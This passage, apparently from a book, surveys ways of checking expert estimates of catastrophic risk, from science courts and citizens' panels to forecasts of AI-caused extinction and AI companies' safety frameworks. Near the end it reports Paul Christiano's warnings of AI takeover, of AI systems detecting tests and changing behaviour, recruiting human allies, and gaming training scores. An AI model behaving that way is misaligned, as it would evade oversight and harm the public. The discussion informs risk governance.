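The best chance to use a science court came in Minnesota, where two utilities wanted to build a high-voltage line across about 170 miles of the state, on towers 180 feet high. Federal agencies had refused to let the line follow interstate highways because it would look ugly, and state agencies had kept it out of wildlife areas, so the utilities planned to run it diagonally across farmers' fields. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) reports that farmers said the towers would obstruct irrigation and the planners had exaggerated the need for electricity, and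 that some feared for their health. A state council rejected the health claims and approved the line, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the decision.

In March 1977 the governor, Rudy Perpich, proposed a science court on health and safety. The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* explains why it never met. The utilities wanted the court to consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted it to consider also whether anyone needed the power line, where else it could go, and whether the utilities should be allowed to take land for it. They also wanted the governor, rather than scientists, to be the judge. Perpich rejected both demands in the spring of 1978. He had already made 175 state troopers available to control the protests. Over the next few years, vandals brought down sixteen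 towers.

Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed the protesters and concluded that health had never been their main grievance. The farmers had emphasised it partly because official procedures, such as environmental impact statements, gave them little opportunity to raise anything else. They mainly resented losing their land without their consent to meet a need they doubted, and even a flawless finding on health would not have addressed that.

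Federal energy officials had more success in 1977, when they used a similar procedure to compare eleven designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for its weaknesses, and a separate panel scored it. The organiser thought some critics had not taken the job seriously enough, but he was pleased that the participants behaved more like scientists than lawyers. Critics sometimes came to support a design when its advocate produced convincing evidence. Kantrowitz thought the procedure worked better than in Minnesota because the energy officials had the power to impose it and the governor did not. The participants also had much less to quarrel about because, unlike in Minnesota, nobody risked losing a farm.

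### Whether facts separate from values

Casper raised the main objection to the science court in 1976, before the Minnesota plan collapsed. He argued that someone has to choose which factual questions matter, and that this choice usually depends on political and moral judgements.

Mazur thought that small trials had answered this. In Syracuse, New York, he refereed between scientists who disagreed about whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines were dangerous. Those who thought they were gave him a list of factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable, so the first group rewrote them, and the opponents generally found the new version much better. The two sides had spent three years in the same controversy and testified at the same hearings without discussing their disagreements directly. Kantrowitz held similar hearings at universities on the chemicals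 that leaked at Love Canal, in New York State, and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system. Mazur reports that in every case the participants isolated the factual questions and found that they disagreed about fewer of them than anyone had thought.

These trials show that people can state a factual dispute clearly once they agree on what it is about. They do not rebut Casper's objection, because the utilities and farmers in Minnesota could not agree on what their dispute was about.

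More important for catastrophic risks, Mazur also found that the claims still in dispute at the end were always ones that nobody could settle, usually for lack of data. Judges would have had little to do except say so, and Mazur came to think that the court didn't need them. A referee could help the two sides produce a list of agreed facts and a shorter list of disputed ones. Weinberg would have called many of the disputed claims trans-scientific. A finding that nobody knows the answer can still be useful, as Lewis's review of the Reactor Safety Study was.

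Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political argument always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into taking part. A voluntary court would therefore struggle to examine a laboratory or company that was already getting its way. Jurs proposed a federal court with ordinary legal powers and scientifically expert judges, whereas Johnson's test was for ordinary judges. Jurs's court would solve the problem of voluntary participation, but it would still need a case it could lawfully hear, and opponents of the colliders never managed to bring one.

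### Posner's review board

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, considered how to review the worst risks. He proposed a permanent body of experts to inform public debate, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* (2020), and wanted lawyers to learn more science. He also suggested a federal board that would review dangerous research and forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. Unlike Kantrowitz's court, the board would decide what risk was acceptable as well as what the facts were.

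Posner wanted such decisions to rest on costs and benefits where possible, and used the Brookhaven collider as an example. He valued 12 billion present and future lives at $50,000 each, which put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. If the collider had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction each year, the expected cost would be $60 million a year, which officials could compare with the value of the research.

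An outsider can follow this calculation and see where to challenge it. The probability was an assumption, and $50,000 was a deliberately low value for a life, since American agencies commonly used several million dollars. At $5 million a life, the expected cost rises to $6 billion a year, far more than the collider was likely to be worth. The board's verdict could therefore depend on the value it gave a life, which is a moral judgement even though the estimate looked technical. Its expert members would have no special authority to make that judgement, and physicists on the board might have the same interest in the research as the reviewers Brookhaven chose.

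### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Kantrowitz and Posner relied on experts to check other experts. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case in which some of the best criticism came from farmers. In early May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Officials first said there would be no lasting problem. In June the government banned the sale and slaughter of sheep from the affected areas and said the ban would last about three weeks.

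The scientists had a reasonable argument for expecting a short ban. Sheep excrete caesium within weeks, so the contamination would fall quickly unless they kept eating more of it. In the clay soils the scientists had in mind, minerals bind caesium and keep it out of the grass. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soils, where caesium remains available to plant roots. The grass took it up year after year, and the sheep kept eating it. The British restrictions at first covered more than 4 million sheep, and officials did not lift the last of them until 2012, 26 years after the accident.

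Wynne interviewed the farmers and described their dealings with the scientists in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. The farmers knew that this grass was scarce and that using it up early would leave them short of feed later. Scientists also tested whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral, would keep caesium out of the vegetation, and fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. The farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason, without acknowledging the warning.

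The farmers also judged the officials by their behaviour. They had heard confident predictions that turned out to be wrong, and they lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor fire in 1957 had released radioactivity. Many suspected that the authorities were blaming Chernobyl for older contamination. *Communicating Risk* (2017), a paper by the Science Advisory Council of Defra, the British environment ministry, cites Wynne's argument that lay people can rationally base their views of risk on the "behaviour and trustworthiness of expert institutions". Someone who doubts a regulator's competence has good reason to expect more accidents than one would calculate by assuming that the regulator does its job.

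But the farmers could not measure caesium or work out from their knowledge of grazing how long it would stay in the plants. Finding its source also took laboratory work by specialists. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained a short-lived form of caesium that had almost vanished from older deposits, so scientists could compare the amounts of the short-lived and longer-lived forms. They eventually attributed about half of the caesium to earlier sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapon tests, which meant the farmers' suspicion was partly right.

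The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans later objected to calling these farmers lay people, since they were experts on hill sheep who lacked certificates. This limits the case for lay review, because a citizen chosen at random would not have known what was wrong with the pens. The example supports including people who know the place where the experts mean to apply a model, but for some catastrophic risks, such as strangelets, no such people exist.

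### Consensus conferences and analytic deliberation

The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament set up in the 1980s, held its first *consensus conference* in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. For each conference, the board usually recruited about 14 citizens with varied backgrounds and no special knowledge of the subject. They spent two weekends learning about it, wrote the questions and helped choose the experts who would answer them. They then questioned the experts in public for a day or two and wrote a report. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but not change its conclusions.

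Danish politicians sometimes acted on the results. After the 1987 conference, parliament left genetic engineering of animals out of a national research programme, as the panel had recommended. A later panel opposed the irradiation of most foods, and parliament largely agreed. It's hard to know how much either panel influenced these decisions. Parliament ended the board's public funding after 2011, and the organisation continued as a private foundation.

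The first American consensus conference, on telecommunications in 1997, had no such connection to a legislature. The political scientist David Guston interviewed nearly everyone involved and found that participants had learned a good deal but that their report had not changed policy. This suggests that lay people can learn enough about a technical subject to write a sensible report, and that the report's influence depends mostly on who has agreed to consider it.

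*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a National Research Council committee, recommended involving the public before the experts had finished their work. Agencies usually completed a risk assessment and then explained it to the public. The committee wanted them to alternate between *analysis*, which answers factual questions by systematic methods, and *deliberation*, in which officials, specialists and those affected discuss what to ask and what the answers mean. For the Kansas laboratory, for instance, ranchers could have asked early on about contaminated boots and nearby auction barns. Analysts would have estimated those risks, and the ranchers could then have questioned the assumptions or asked about something else.

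This is a better answer to Casper than the science court was, because the people affected help to choose the questions. But it takes time and requires the number of people affected to be manageable, and a risk of human extinction affects everyone. In 2008 the Council reviewed the evidence on environmental decisions and concluded that public participation improves their quality and legitimacy when it is run well. Badly run participation could leave people more distrustful.

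### Citizens' panels on AI

Many citizens' panels on AI have met in the past few years. Missions Publiques (2024) published the report of 60 Belgians, drawn by lot, who discussed the subject for three months. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one of the best documented panels since then, which met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and received 734 replies. Of those who replied, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them by a weighted lottery. The volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a degree, and the lottery corrected for this.

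The panel heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues and agreed on 20 proposals. It asked for a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards. In their opening message, the members also called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. None of the proposals deals specifically with AI escaping human control, although 63 per cent of people surveyed beforehand were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

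American researchers have used larger groups and compared them with people who did not deliberate. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The deliberators discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. The lab's *AI Wearables* describes work with Meta on privacy and AI wearables, with 300 participants in the United States and 250 in India. In another of the lab's forums, on AI agents, participants favoured low-risk uses. They were wary of medical and financial uses but open to them with safeguards such as privacy protection and user control (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab).

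In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people for a day, but many came from government, the health service, finance and universities, so this was not a panel of ordinary citizens. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that they wanted, among other things, a law requiring private companies to show a public benefit before using Scottish health data. An Irish parliamentary committee has also recommended a citizens' assembly on AI (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*).

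None of these groups considered an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Their work is evidence that lay people can agree on rules for a technical subject, but not that they can review a risk estimate.

AI companies have had little obligation to act on such groups' recommendations. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised an OpenAI programme on public input in 2023, reviews several such efforts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. OpenAI paid ten teams to develop methods, but in her view the programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Anthropic and a partner organisation drew up principles from the views of about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, that model gave less biased answers than the standard version. But a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts, wrote the new set of principles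 that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026. Landemore is a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, so she has a stake in the question too.

She and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, have since proposed a global assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that rival companies and governments would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, and that a body independent of all of them could help provide that assurance. That body would need reliable information about what the companies were doing, which citizens could not collect for themselves.

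### Who briefs the panel

Lay people depend on the experts who teach them about a subject. In Switzerland, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre that organised and partly funded the assembly, gave the main introduction to AI. Members left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with. They also asked the government for lasting funds for AI research and named the university as a possible recipient. They rated the university team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could not easily have noticed any argument that had been left out.

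This doesn't show that the briefing was biased. Universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey, and people may like AI better once they understand it. A control group like Stanford's can help show whether deliberation changed people's minds, but not whether the briefing was fair.

Organisers have tried to reduce this dependence by having experts disagree in front of the panel. At an earlier Meta forum on chatbots, "panels of competing experts" answered questions from 1,545 participants in four countries, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The Danish method goes further by letting citizens help choose the experts. Both methods require qualified opponents, who would have been hard to find at Brookhaven because most of the qualified physicists hoped the collider would run.

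Another reply is to give panels questions that depend less on expertise. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept, setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judging afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. Xiyue considers them poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study the risk of human extinction, have also called for more democratic methods in their field.

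A panel could have set the limit on acceptable risk that Kent found missing at Brookhaven. If it had chosen one in a billion per year, the physicists would have had to argue that the collider met that limit. The panel would still have needed someone to tell it whether their argument was sound.

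## Forecasts of human extinction and of AI catastrophe

A citizens' panel asking how likely human extinction is would probably consult someone from *existential risk studies*, a small academic field that examines events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many of its members consider advanced AI the greatest danger. Critics mostly accuse the field, and AI researchers with similar fears, of alarmism, whereas critics in the engineering cases accused experts of complacency. Outsiders have as much reason to check a frightening estimate as a reassuring one, because a government that believes an exaggerated estimate may restrict a useful technology needlessly.

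### How people arrive at the numbers

The simplest method is personal judgement. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from AI at 1 in 10. A survey collects many such judgements and reports the average or the median. Combining them cancels random errors but not a bias that the respondents share.

Other forecasters split the event into steps, estimate the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiply those chances together. In a summary of AI forecasts written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar lists the main steps of one such estimate, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith.

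1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level: 65 per cent.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 per cent.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy: 40 per cent.
4. Some deployed systems will then seek power and do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars: 65 per cent.

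The product is about 14 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe, which requires more to go wrong, was about 5 per cent.

The method resembles a reactor engineer's event tree. Engineers could count pump failures, but all of Carlsmith's inputs are judgements. Lowering each of the four figures by ten percentage points gives an answer of 6 per cent, and raising each by ten points gives 25 per cent. Critics can at least see which step they disagree with.

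In a forecasting tournament, organisers reward people for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Nobody can yet score these estimates on the event itself. If AI hasn't caused human extinction by 2100, a forecaster who gave it a 3 per cent chance will score almost as well as one who gave it 0.38 per cent, since both considered that outcome likely.

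### A small field and its definitions

In December 2021 two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge, published a long critique of it, *Democratising Risk*. They point out that most of the field's members worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and that a few very rich donors paid for much of the research. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, had by then given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

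Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook "techno-utopian". It combines the beliefs that technology should carry people beyond their present biology, that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything happening now. Without trying to refute these beliefs, they argue that few people hold all of them and that the field has built them into what it measures.

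The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens early extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. He counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as such a loss, so a world in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology is an existential catastrophe, as is extinction in a nuclear war. Two experts who agree about every fact could therefore give different probabilities because they disagree about what makes a future good. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 also covers more than extinction, although journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance that humanity will die out.

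The same values influence which remedies people propose. Ord ranked AI as the largest risk but recommended research on making it safe, not a halt to development. Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing cameras and microphones, in case a future invention let individuals destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp fear that a government could use a speculative threat to justify emergency powers, so that an exaggerated warning would itself do great harm.

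They want researchers to keep the probability of extinction separate from the ethics of what makes a future valuable. They also want the field to recruit people with other values and training, and to submit its policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They base this partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of individually stronger but similar people. That result depends on members being able to recognise a better answer once somebody finds it. It supports including more people in the search for ways a catastrophe might happen, but is weaker evidence that they would settle on a better probability.

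### What happened when they published

Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Kemp had chosen as likely sceptics. Many engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend donors. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute, and that several people had thanked them privately but would not criticise the field under their own names.

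Cremer said she did not know whether the fear was justified. Funders replied under the post that it was not. One wrote that whoever had issued the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of another fund offered to pay for critiques. Cremer's account gives only one side and names nobody. But even a groundless fear of losing money can keep critics quiet. Goldman's formula implies that agreement among the remaining experts is then weaker evidence that they are right.

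Some readers thought the paper was weak. One commenter complained that it covered too much, asserted more than it argued, and ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a say in a democratic process. *Technocracy vs populism*, a pseudonymous reply (freedomandutility, 2021), recast the dispute as a choice between following expert opinion and following public opinion. Relying on the public protects against experts' self-interest and brings in more moral views, which helps when people are very uncertain, but relying on experts makes more sense when one option is far better than another and a mistake would do serious harm. Extinction involves both great uncertainty and enormous stakes, so these criteria don't clearly favor either group.

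In the discussion below it, a commenter called Taymon defended experts more firmly. Taymon argued that the public often holds inconsistent opinions, citing a poll in which nearly 70 per cent of Americans wanted aggressive action on climate change but only a third would pay an extra $100 a year in tax for it. Taymon also thought that, in hindsight, people would more often side with the experts of the day on moral disputes such as slavery, and gave the example of William Wilberforce, who campaigned in Parliament against the slave trade. Wilberforce is an odd example, since he was a politician whose cause had mass petitions behind it, and Taymon admitted that nobody had checked whether such cases were typical. The poll is better evidence, but it concerns what people want and will pay for. Cremer and Kemp were asking who should decide which risks are worth taking, and expertise about AI does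 not settle that.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. The rest were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events up to about two years ahead.

Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams through several stages, explaining their reasons and trying to change one another's minds. The institute paid prizes for persuasive explanations. For dates after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. The idea is that if careful thought brings people closer to the truth, the best guess about other careful people's answers is one's own best estimate. But people who share an error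 can earn high scores by predicting that error.

Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI. About 30 AI specialists answered these questions.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 per cent of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
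| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, although the organisers had offered money for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

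The groups disagreed about more than how soon powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

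There is some reason to distrust the specialists' higher figures because of who took part. About 42 per cent of all the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Roughly half of the specialists dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually concerned. People who were better at predicting others' answers also tended to give lower risks, and the organisers treated this as possible evidence for the lower figures. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

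The organisers also surveyed the public, who gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Commenters on the institute's announcement highlighted this finding, which had surprised its staff. It matters for proposals to have citizens supply the probabilities. Nobody has shown how much the same effect distorts experts' answers.

### Scoring the first predictions

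By the second half of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. These are the probabilities each group gave to the results AI systems achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

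| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But much the same advances in AI produced all four, so the evidence for the specialists is a good deal weaker than that. The olympiad result alone was nearly four times as likely under the specialists' forecasts.

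Over all 38 questions, however, the specialists and the other group were about equally accurate, and both had been too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than they would have by simply assuming that nothing would change. Members of the public did much worse and would have ranked around the third percentile of participants.

Participants who had been more accurate in the short run were no more and no less worried about extinction than the others, so the scores did not show whose fears were justified. The superforecasters' low estimates for AI rested partly on an expectation of slow progress. Their own answers imply that they should now raise those estimates, but only to about 1 per cent. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. In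 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the specialists 9 per cent.

### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard all such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a state needs reasons it can explain to the public before it limits people's freedom, and that a forecaster can supply them in only three ways.

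An *inductive* estimate relies on similar past events, as when an insurer uses the accident records of comparable drivers. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

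A *deductive* estimate relies on a trusted model. Astronomers can work out the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand how size, frequency and energy are related. No comparable theory exists for technology and politics.

That leaves *subjective* estimates, which the two authors call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They use a thought experiment about two forecasters to argue that a good record on other questions is little reason to trust such estimates. F knows the true probability of every event. G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so calls a one-in-a-million event ten thousand times too likely. This affects G's forecasts for only the rarest 1 per cent of events, and changes the scores on those only slightly. Under the *Brier score*, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, F's average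 advantage is less than a millionth of a point. The two authors calculate that detecting it would take about a trillion forecasts, or a hundred million under another common scoring rule.

This overstates the difficulty, because F and G are forecasting different events, so differences in luck outweigh differences in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and around 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the Brier score. If every question concerned an event with less than a 1 per cent chance, about 1,000 would be enough. Tournaments could therefore test whether people exaggerate ordinary rare events, but they could not show that someone who forecasts those events well is also good at forecasting human extinction.

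Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect exaggerated estimates. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and in some circles a high *p(doom)*, or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, has become a way to show commitment. Giving a number also does not guarantee clear communication. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent.

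They mostly leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict AI have to justify their figures. But they also say that restrictions would probably increase the danger. One reader objected that such deep uncertainty should make them less confident about that too. They still want governments to adopt measures that help whether the risk is large or negligible.

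### Why a low bar may be enough

Huw Price, a philosopher who used to direct a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI and extinction as fearmongering. Because wrongly dismissing the danger could lead to extinction, he places the burden of proof on those who want to set it aside. Hospitals apply the same reasoning when they treat many cases of chest pain as possible heart attacks and accept that most of these alarms will be false.

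Price needs only a reason to think that the risk is not minute, not a precise probability. He puts serious accidents in commercial aviation at roughly 1 in 10 million flights, and suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that threatens the species. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is tens of thousands of times higher. In a population of 8 billion, it implies about 30 million expected deaths. The superforecasters were the sceptical group in the tournament, but they too gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters.

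Narayanan and Kapoor would say that 0.38 per cent has no better basis than any other figure. They compare such forecasts to an unexplained announcement that aliens will probably land within ten years. Price's principle needs some filter against invented dangers, or it would always favour the most lurid story. The test proposed for collider lawsuits, whether qualified scientists have published a mechanism and taken it seriously, would work here too. The risk of losing control of AI passes this test because leading researchers in the field have described how it could happen, though others of equal standing disagree.

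The shuttle case also supports Price, since Roger Boisjoly was right about Challenger's seals although he could not quantify his worry. But NASA could have acted on his warning by waiting for warmer weather, whereas halting AI development would delay medicines and much else. To decide whether that is worthwhile, a government has to know roughly whether the danger is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000. Price makes a strong case for investigating the risk and building institutions to manage it. His principle does not determine how much a society should give up, and doubts about the numbers matter most for that decision.

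### What 272 experts said about the next five years

The largest recent exercise used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took 272 experts through three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts divided their probability among levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic.

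The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, was 21.5 per cent. When the experts assumed practical countermeasures, their estimates stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and above 5 per cent for all 24.

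These figures are much higher than the tournament's, but the Delphi study counted much smaller events as "catastrophic". A million deaths qualified, as did financial losses above $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005. The tournament's definition required the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity, or over 800 million people. The Delphi study also reports averages, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, whereas the tournament reported medians. Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the results.

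The answers about responsibility depend less on doubtful probabilities. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that those best placed to reduce the risks have weaker incentives to do so, because other people would suffer most of the harm.

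### Paul Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

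He has also put the chance of an AI takeover at about 10% in the coming year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% within three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a 1 in 3 chance that, on the current course, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If a takeover requires such a system, his two one-year figures imply about a 30% chance that people would lose control of it that year if it existed.

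Christiano's numbers are personal judgements, but his reasons can be examined. According to Patel, he thinks that stopping models from gaming their training scores will help for the next few generations, but that no current approach on its own has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* his warnings that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour, and that a hostile system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether to blame the AI, the company or the state. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their research and models from being stolen. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field seldom considers stopping, but this no longer applies to Christiano, one of its best-known members.

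Goldman advises looking at an expert's interests, and Christiano's are mixed. He has spent his career on AI safety and founded a research centre devoted to it, so a high estimate makes his work look more important. But he also once led safety research at OpenAI and recently joined its foundation's board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. Someone with those ties has little to gain from telling the public that work like OpenAI's may lead to a takeover within a year.

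Short deadlines also make Christiano slightly easier to hold to account than people who forecast for 2100. If a sceptic puts the chance of a takeover in the coming year at 1 in 10,000 and none has happened by November 2027, the sceptic will have given that outcome only 1.1 times the probability that Christiano did. Three years without a takeover would favour the sceptic by a factor of two, but only if the companies had not taken the steps Christiano asked for.

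## Evaluators inside AI companies

Paul Christiano's warning is about AI systems that companies may build within the next three years, and those companies hold most of the evidence that could strengthen or weaken it. Their staff watch how a model behaves during training, use it in their own research before releasing it, and decide how much risk is acceptable. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish and on tests of finished models. In autumn 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work in a company's offices with access to some of the same systems, records and staff as its own risk assessors.

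### What the companies publish

AI companies publish several kinds of documents about severe risks. A *safety framework* sets out a company's rules for assessing these risks and acting on the results. A *model report*, or *system card*, describes the tests the company ran on one model. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Some companies also publish general accounts of their precautions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers research, internal use and public release.

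AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to less than a reader might expect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

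Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which are as hard to check as "serious possibility", a phrase that Sherman Kent's colleagues had all understood differently. Most frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development, which made those commitments almost impossible to break. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. Outsiders could not tell whether those companies had learned something new or had grown used to a danger, as NASA did with the shuttle's seals.

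The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. The reviewers used a standard that three of them had helped write. But a company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so an unrealistic standard does not fully explain the low marks.

### Why testing a finished model is not enough

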